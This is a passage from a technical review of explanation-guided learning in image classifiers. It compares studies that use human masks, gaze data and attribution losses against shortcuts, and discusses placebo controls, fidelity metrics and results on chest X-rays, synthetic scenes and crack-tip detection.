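If corrections work by improving explanations, models with more plausible explanations should be more accurate. Ying and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two across their models on the computer-generated scenes (0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19).

They then grouped about four million individual predictions by the fidelity of the explanation. To measure fidelity, they kept only the objects with the highest attributions and checked whether the network stayed confident, then removed those objects and checked whether its confidence fell. When fidelity was high, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible explanations to about 90% for the most plausible. When fidelity was low, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

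This makes sense because when a faithful explanation highlights the wrong object, the network did use that object, while an unfaithful explanation shows little about what the network used. The finding is good evidence that plausibility alone is a poor sign of a correct model.

Ying and colleagues suggest that human masks raise accuracy by making faithful explanations more plausible. Their averages don't clearly support this. VisFIS raised accuracy on the shifted scenes by 7 points, but the rank correlation between its explanations and the human ones fell from 0.29 to 0.23. Fidelity improved on the test that keeps the top objects and got worse on the test that removes them. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern in individual predictions isn't necessarily causal.

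They also tested whether "right for the right reason" metrics can predict accuracy after a shift. The three metrics were accuracy on the relevant objects alone, confidence on the irrelevant objects alone, and how often the prediction stayed the same when some irrelevant objects were added. In each of 10,000 rounds, they fitted a statistical model to the results of 90 networks and used it to predict the accuracy of 10 others after the shift. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on the computer-generated scenes.

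| Information used for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on relevant objects alone | 0.33 |
| Stability when irrelevant objects are added | 0.16 |
| Confidence on irrelevant objects alone | 0.02 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.86 |
| Ordinary accuracy and all three metrics | 0.85 |
| Ordinary accuracy and average confidence | 0.91 |

The metrics gave no information beyond ordinary accuracy. One reason may be that they hide objects with the same placeholder that several of the losses use in training, so they partly measure how a network has learned to treat the placeholder. For example, training with Uncertainty alone made the network far worse on the relevant objects but slightly better on the shifted test.

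The result may not apply to other kinds of shift. Ordinary accuracy remained a good guide when Ying and colleagues changed the frequencies of answers, but it is a very bad guide on Decoy MNIST, where the grey square inflates it.

### Later controls

Placebos have since become more varied. *GazeAct* (2026) trains robots to handle objects, using a loss that draws the network's attention to where a human operator looked. It compares real gaze with three substitutes: equal attention everywhere, attention to the centre of the image, and the output of software that predicts which areas stand out. The software's predictions helped on some tasks, but real gaze had the highest success rate on all of them. The central target is useful because it tests whether looking at the middle would be enough.

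Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, used substitutes that carry some real information. Their loss compares a network's heatmap with areas that people marked or looked at. They replaced these areas with automatic outlines of the whole face, iris or chest region. For one network, DenseNet, AUC changed as follows:

| Task | No correction | Automatic outlines | Human areas |
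|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting synthetic faces | 0.528 | 0.615 | 0.714 |
| Detecting fake irises | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.929 |
| Detecting abnormal chest X-rays | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.762 |

Across the three tasks and three networks, between 17% and 47% of the gain remained with the outlines. The rest depended on the more specific areas that people chose. The gain that remained could come from regularisation or from guiding the network to roughly the right area, and only a comparison with a random mask would distinguish the two.

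Other controls test parts of the method besides the masks. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) predicts events in first-person video, and its gaze loss raised the main score from 0.653 to 0.751. The network also had an extra attention block, but a block without the gaze loss reached only 0.670. Training on images with the gaze drawn on them reached 0.687. Neither the block nor exposure to gaze explains most of the gain, though a general effect of the gaze loss still could.

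*Where Not to Learn* (2026) includes two controls that use the same masks as its attribution loss, but only to alter the training images. One randomly replaces the background with an average value. If such a control performs equally well, the masks were useful but the attribution loss was unnecessary.

For explanations in words, the usual placebo is an explanation from another example. With these, Ludan and colleagues got about a quarter of the gain on two tasks. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tested the same swap in prompts, without training. Explanations from other examples in the same dataset had mixed effects, while those from a different dataset consistently lowered performance.

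Even if a gain depends on the correct masks, it may not justify the work of making them. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, Metzner, Gao and Herrmannova (2025) trained clinical text classifiers on 128,649 pathology reports, with 99,125 human rationales added as extra training examples. Adding the rationales improved accuracy less than adding more labelled reports did. Boyd and colleagues found a larger benefit for the effort on images, where ordinary training needed 2.4 times as much data to match their method on irises and 6.1 times on chest X-rays. The chest X-ray cues also took almost no extra work to collect, because an eye tracker recorded them while radiologists wrote their usual reports.

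## Testing whether the behaviour changed with the explanation

A placebo test can show that a gain depended on what people marked, but not whether the model now uses different evidence. Testing that requires measuring the explanation and the behaviour separately, on data where the experimenter controls the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues published such a comparison in 2026, covering three kinds of shortcut, each at three strengths, with two networks and four losses.

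### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

Each image in their benchmark shows a garment from Fashion-MNIST, resized, rotated and placed at random on a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. The network has to name the type of garment, and the garment's outline serves as an exact mask of the relevant part. The researchers then added one of three shortcuts:

- Patch: the colour of a square in the upper-left corner goes with the type of garment.
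- Background: the subject of the photograph goes with the type of garment, so that most coats might appear in front of ships, for example.
- Colour: a tint over the whole image goes with the type of garment.

The strength of a shortcut, p, is the probability that it matches the garment. In training, p is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. There are ten types of garment, so the match is random when p is 0.1. Each version has 20,000 training images and two test sets of 5,000. The shortcut is as strong in the unshifted test set as in training, and random in the shifted one. Another version has no shortcut.

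The networks were ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and ViT-B/16, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The four losses came from VisFIS: Sufficiency and Uncertainty, which hide part of the image, and the attribution losses Invariance and Alignment. Without any of these losses, stronger shortcuts raised accuracy on the unshifted test set and lowered it on the shifted one, most of all with patches and tints. The networks had evidently learned the shortcuts that the losses were meant to correct.

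Dembinsky and colleagues tried five penalty weights from 0.05 to 1 for each loss and reported the one that did best on the shifted test set. This slightly exaggerates the gains, because the best of five scores is partly due to luck.

### Showing the network one kind of evidence at a time

To measure reliance, the researchers made two kinds of diagnostic image. A foreground-only image keeps the garment and replaces everything else with a plain average background. A shortcut-only image shows the patch on that plain background, the photograph with the garment covered, or the tint alone. The shortcut always matches the label in these images, so a network that relies on it completely can score 100%. The measure is the difference between the two accuracies:

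Φ = A_foreground − A_shortcut

Suppose a network scores 40% on garments alone and 90% on patches alone, so its Φ is −50 points. If a correction changes the scores to 70% and 30%, Φ rises to +40. But if the scores change to 30% and 50%, Φ still rises, to −20, even though the network now recognises clothes less well. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore report both accuracies. Uncertainty sometimes had this effect, lowering accuracy on both the shortcut and the garment.

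The uncorrected ResNet-18 relied mainly on the patch at every strength. When the shortcut was a background or a tint, the model relied mainly on the garment while the shortcut was weak, and increasingly on the shortcut as the shortcut grew stronger.

The foreground-only test gives Sufficiency an advantage over the attribution losses, because Sufficiency trains the network on the same kind of image, a garment against a plain average background. Some of its improvement could come from familiarity with this format, without any change in how the network responds when a patch is present. Accuracy on the shifted test set doesn't have this problem, because those images are complete.

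### Accuracy under the shift

Sufficiency raised accuracy on the shifted test set by up to 4.8 points on average, while Invariance and Alignment raised it by at most 1.6. The gains were clearest with patches and with strong background shortcuts. In the same settings, Sufficiency raised ResNet-18's accuracy on garments alone and made the shortcut less dominant. Tests on complete images and on isolated evidence gave consistent results, so it is reasonable to conclude that the network's behaviour changed.

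None of the losses helped noticeably when there was no shortcut, and they helped little when the shortcut was weak. Combining all four losses sometimes greatly reduced reliance on patches and backgrounds, but didn't reliably keep the best gains of the individual losses. Dembinsky and colleagues reused the weights they had chosen for each loss separately, so tuning them jointly might have worked better. The transformer showed the same general pattern, but had less room to improve because it started with higher accuracy.

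Many of the gains came with lower accuracy on the unshifted test set, which can happen even when a correction works. With p = 0.95, a network that uses only the shortcut scores 95% on the unshifted set and 10% on the shifted one. A network that uses only the garment and classifies 85% of garments correctly scores 85% on both. Replacing the first network with the second therefore loses 10 points on the unshifted set and gains 75 on the shifted one, but someone who tracked only unshifted accuracy would reject the better network. A drop in unshifted accuracy is not evidence enough that a correction worked, because a penalty that damages the network also causes one.

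### Why a tint resists masking

Hiding everything except the garment removes a patch or a background photograph, but a tint covers the garment too. With p = 0.95, the tint still matches the right label in 95% of the masked training images, so training on these images rewards the network for using the tint.

The attribution losses have the same weakness. Invariance penalises attribution outside the garment, but a network can detect the tint from the garment's own pixels without being penalised. Alignment even rewards attribution to those pixels. All the losses gave smaller or less regular improvements on tinted images than on the other shortcuts. Invariance and Alignment compared better with Sufficiency on tinted images than elsewhere, but their gains still fell short of Sufficiency's best results on the other shortcuts.

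*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports a related problem in models that use concepts. Its theory and experiments show that information about a shortcut can persist in the concepts after regularisation, especially when the shortcut correlates with other input features or with the output. A more direct remedy for a tint would be to randomly recolour copies of the training images, which needs no mask. Dembinsky and colleagues didn't test this.

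### Better heatmaps without a matching change in behaviour

The two attribution losses mainly improved plausibility. They raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average, far more than they raised accuracy. Sufficiency, which changed behaviour most, improved plausibility only modestly. The heatmap's overlap with the garment's shape improved less than the share of attribution did, so the networks' attribution moved onto the garment without tracing its outline.

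Dembinsky and colleagues explain the result with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A heatmap on the garment is some evidence that a network uses the garment, provided nobody has trained the network's explanations. Once agreement with the mask is part of the loss, training can increase that agreement in any way the parameters allow, including ways that barely affect the predictions. Work outside EGL confirms that this is possible. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes several results in which explanation maps changed greatly while the network's predictions stayed nearly the same.

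However, the experiment may understate what attribution losses can do. The largest penalty weight was 1, even though the Invariance loss was sometimes 100 times smaller than the prediction loss, especially for the transformer. Dembinsky and colleagues consider the range sufficient because even small weights changed the explanations and larger ones added little. But changing the behaviour might have required a larger weight than changing the explanations did. They also trained only with input gradients, so a penalty on another explainer could give different results.

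The ranking of the losses isn't universal either. In experiments by Ying and colleagues on computer-generated scenes, Alignment alone helped slightly more than Sufficiency alone. However, the shift in those experiments was a change in how often each answer is correct, which is very different from making a coloured patch uninformative.

### When fidelity falls after a correction

If a correction changes both the heatmap and the behaviour, one might expect the heatmap to remain a good description of the network. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this by replacing pixels with an average value, 5% at a time. They did it once from the highest attribution to the lowest and once in the opposite order, and recorded whether the network kept its original prediction. The fidelity score is:

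DDS = Σ (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Here n is the number of steps. M_i is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after step i when the most important pixels are removed first, and 0 if it isn't. L_i is the same for the order that starts with the least important pixels. A faithful heatmap gives a high score because removing its highest-ranked pixels changes the prediction early, while removing its lowest-ranked ones doesn't. The last factor gives early steps the most weight. With 20 steps, the first four have 58% of the total.

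Changes in fidelity followed no clear pattern across networks, explainers and shortcuts. Invariance and Alignment sometimes improved it, mainly for gradient-based explainers on ResNet-18, but much less consistently than they improved plausibility. Sufficiency often lowered it on ResNet-18. With the strongest background shortcut, Sufficiency raised the preference for the garment and accuracy on shifted data, but lowered fidelity for all six explainers.

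The same thing happened with the strongest patch shortcut when the researchers used all four losses together. ResNet-18 became more accurate under the shift, recognised more garments shown alone and relied less on patches shown alone, and its heatmaps lay more on the garment. But fidelity fell across the explainers. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heatmap changed more than the behaviour did, so it no longer showed the network's remaining sensitivity to the patch. The uncorrected network's heatmap could score well on fidelity because it highlighted the patch, which the network did use.

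The way the score works suggests another possible reason. A patch is compact, so removing a few highlighted pixels can destroy the evidence at once. A garment is larger, and a network may still recognise it when a sleeve is missing. If the prediction changes at the fifth step instead of the first, the score falls 58% below its maximum, even if the heatmap ranks every pixel correctly. So a lower score after a correction may only mean that the network uses more spread-out evidence. The score is safer for comparing two explainers on one network than for comparing networks that use different evidence.

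### Heatmaps and generalisation in chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues had already questioned the link between good heatmaps and good generalisation. They set out to show that the two improve together, but found this only on artificial images.

The network had to tell whether each of those images contained one cross or two. In the 500 training images, a box in the bottom left or bottom right corner indicated the answer, and the researchers reversed its position in the test images. The uncorrected network learned to use the box and ranked the test images in exactly the wrong order, with an AUC of 0. The correction methods made it use the crosses more, though training with penalties on input gradients was unstable. Across training runs, networks whose heatmaps overlapped more with the crosses tended to generalise better.

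The network trained on images with everything outside the mask shuffled was an exception. It generalised well, but its heatmaps still highlighted the box. Its training images never contained an intact box, so it could not have learned which answer went with which corner.

They then trained networks on real chest X-rays for two tasks. One was the pneumonia task, in which the view of the X-ray predicted the disease. The other was detecting an enlarged heart in images from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from one collection, and in testing, 90% came from the other. The mask for the enlarged heart task was a circle that excluded only the edges of the image. The mask for pneumonia consisted of boxes around the diseased areas.

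The table compares AUC with the overlap between mask and heatmap, averaged over ten runs. To compute the overlap, Viviano and colleagues selected the pixels that Integrated Gradients scored highest, taking as many as the mask contains. They divided the number of pixels in both the mask and this selection by the number in either.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
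|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Outside of mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Similar activations with and without shuffling (ActDiff) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Activations that a second network can't tell apart | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

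On pneumonia, the network with the best AUC had the heatmaps that overlapped least with the radiologists' boxes. Its overlap of 0.02 means only about 4% of the highlighted pixels lay inside the boxes, compared with about 10% for the uncorrected network. A radiologist choosing between networks by their heatmaps would have preferred GradMask, which did no better than guessing. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures, but the highest AUC came from a method that barely changed the overlap.

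Better heatmaps also brought little benefit when hospital and disease were unrelated. In that setting, GradMask raised the overlap on the heart task from 0.42 to 0.48 but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. ActDiff lowered the AUC to 0.63, although a much smaller penalty weight restored it to 0.93.

The X-ray shortcuts resemble the tint more than the patch. The angle of an X-ray changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso look, and two collections can differ throughout the image, so a network can find the shortcut inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues give this as a likely reason for their results, and suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a specific location in the image. In their artificial images, the box lay outside the mask, and heatmaps and accuracy did improve together, which supports this explanation. The study is good evidence against judging a network by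 its heatmaps, but weaker evidence against using masks on shortcuts they can isolate.

The poor results for Ross and colleagues' penalty need careful interpretation, because an automatic search chose the smallest weight allowed, 0.0001, on both tasks, so the penalty had almost no effect. In a separate experiment with a weight of 1, it still did no better than ordinary training.

That experiment also shows how much these methods depend on shifted validation data. Viviano and colleagues gave the validation set the same 90% link as the training set. On pneumonia, the uncorrected network had an AUC of 0.92 on the validation set and 0.37 on the test set, where every method scored below 0.5. They recommend validating on data from a different environment, where background conditions are likely to differ even if nobody knows which ones matter.

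### Evidence in favour of attribution losses

Attribution losses look better when the shortcut has a clear location and the mask leaves it out. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) trained networks to increase the share of positive attribution inside a box around the object. Their loss doesn't require the heatmap to fill the box, so the network can ignore any background inside it. One test used composite pictures of birds. In training, land birds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, but in the test pictures each kind was equally likely to appear on either. They report that boxes on a small number of training images improved generalisation to the test pictures.

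Recent results on ordinary test data are also favourable, though they are weaker evidence about shortcuts. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a loss that subtracts the average Grad-CAM heat inside an object's outline from the average heat outside it. They trained six networks on each of three collections: breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations, and averaged 88.8% compared with 85.6%. Fidelity also improved in tests that removed or restored the highlighted pixels first.

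In the same experiments, Hundal and colleagues trained networks with target regions taken from the pretrained model CLIP. This comparison works almost like a placebo, because the targets were poor. The resulting heatmaps overlapped the objects by only about 5% on average, compared with 61% for accurate outlines. Average accuracy was still 87.5%, so the networks kept well over half of the gain over ordinary training. For a transformer on the pet photographs, the overlap was 80.2% with outlines and 3.2% with CLIP's regions, but accuracy was nearly the same, at 85.5% and 85.9%. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit is better explanations, with smaller and less certain gains in performance.

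Dembinsky and colleagues argue that attribution losses can still be useful when the target reflects what causes the label, and cite work on metal fatigue as an example. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a crack in aluminium sheet from measurements of how the surface moves under load. Ordinary networks tended to use the path of the crack, where the measurements contain artefacts. The stress field around the crack tip is better evidence, and known equations describe it. The researchers used this field as the target for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, so nobody had to draw masks.

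They tried the stress field in two forms, one with only zeros and ones and the other with gradual values. They also tried two misleading targets, which drew the heatmap towards the corners of the image. They trained for 30 epochs without the explanation penalty, then 370 with it. The table gives averages over ten networks for each target. Reliability is the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected area, measured here on a different, larger test piece. The fidelity score measures how well the prediction survives noise on the highlighted pixels. Lower is better for both the loss and the fidelity score.

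| Target | Validation loss | Reliability | Fidelity score before penalty | Fidelity score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, zeros and ones | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Stress field, gradual | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Two corners, gradual | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both physical targets lowered the validation loss and made the explanations more faithful, while the misleading targets made them less faithful. The attribution loss succeeded here, and the result with misleading targets shows that the improvement didn't come from the penalty alone.

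The evidence on new data is less clear. The two physical targets describe the same stress field, but one had the highest reliability and the other had the lowest, and the latter's ten networks varied very widely. Together, the two targets were not significantly more reliable than no target. Talies and colleagues found a significant advantage for the better one (p = 0.015), but they singled it out because it had done best, and a standard correction for their four comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.06. The new data also had no labels, so reliability doesn't measure whether the marked area is in the right place.

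The physical targets may also have helped because they marked roughly where the crack tip was. Talies and colleagues used one fixed stress pattern and positioned it with the labelled crack tip. The ordinary training label covers only 25 pixels, and a large region around the same point could make learning easier even if its shape had no physical meaning. The misleading targets did not mark the tip, so a plain disc centred on it would be a fairer control.

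Dembinsky and colleagues left a test with deliberately uninformative masks for future work, and the misleading targets used by Talies and colleagues also come close to that test. Talies and colleagues moved the heatmaps towards an empty corner, though less completely than towards the stress field. The networks still found crack tips in the validation images about as well as networks trained without a target.
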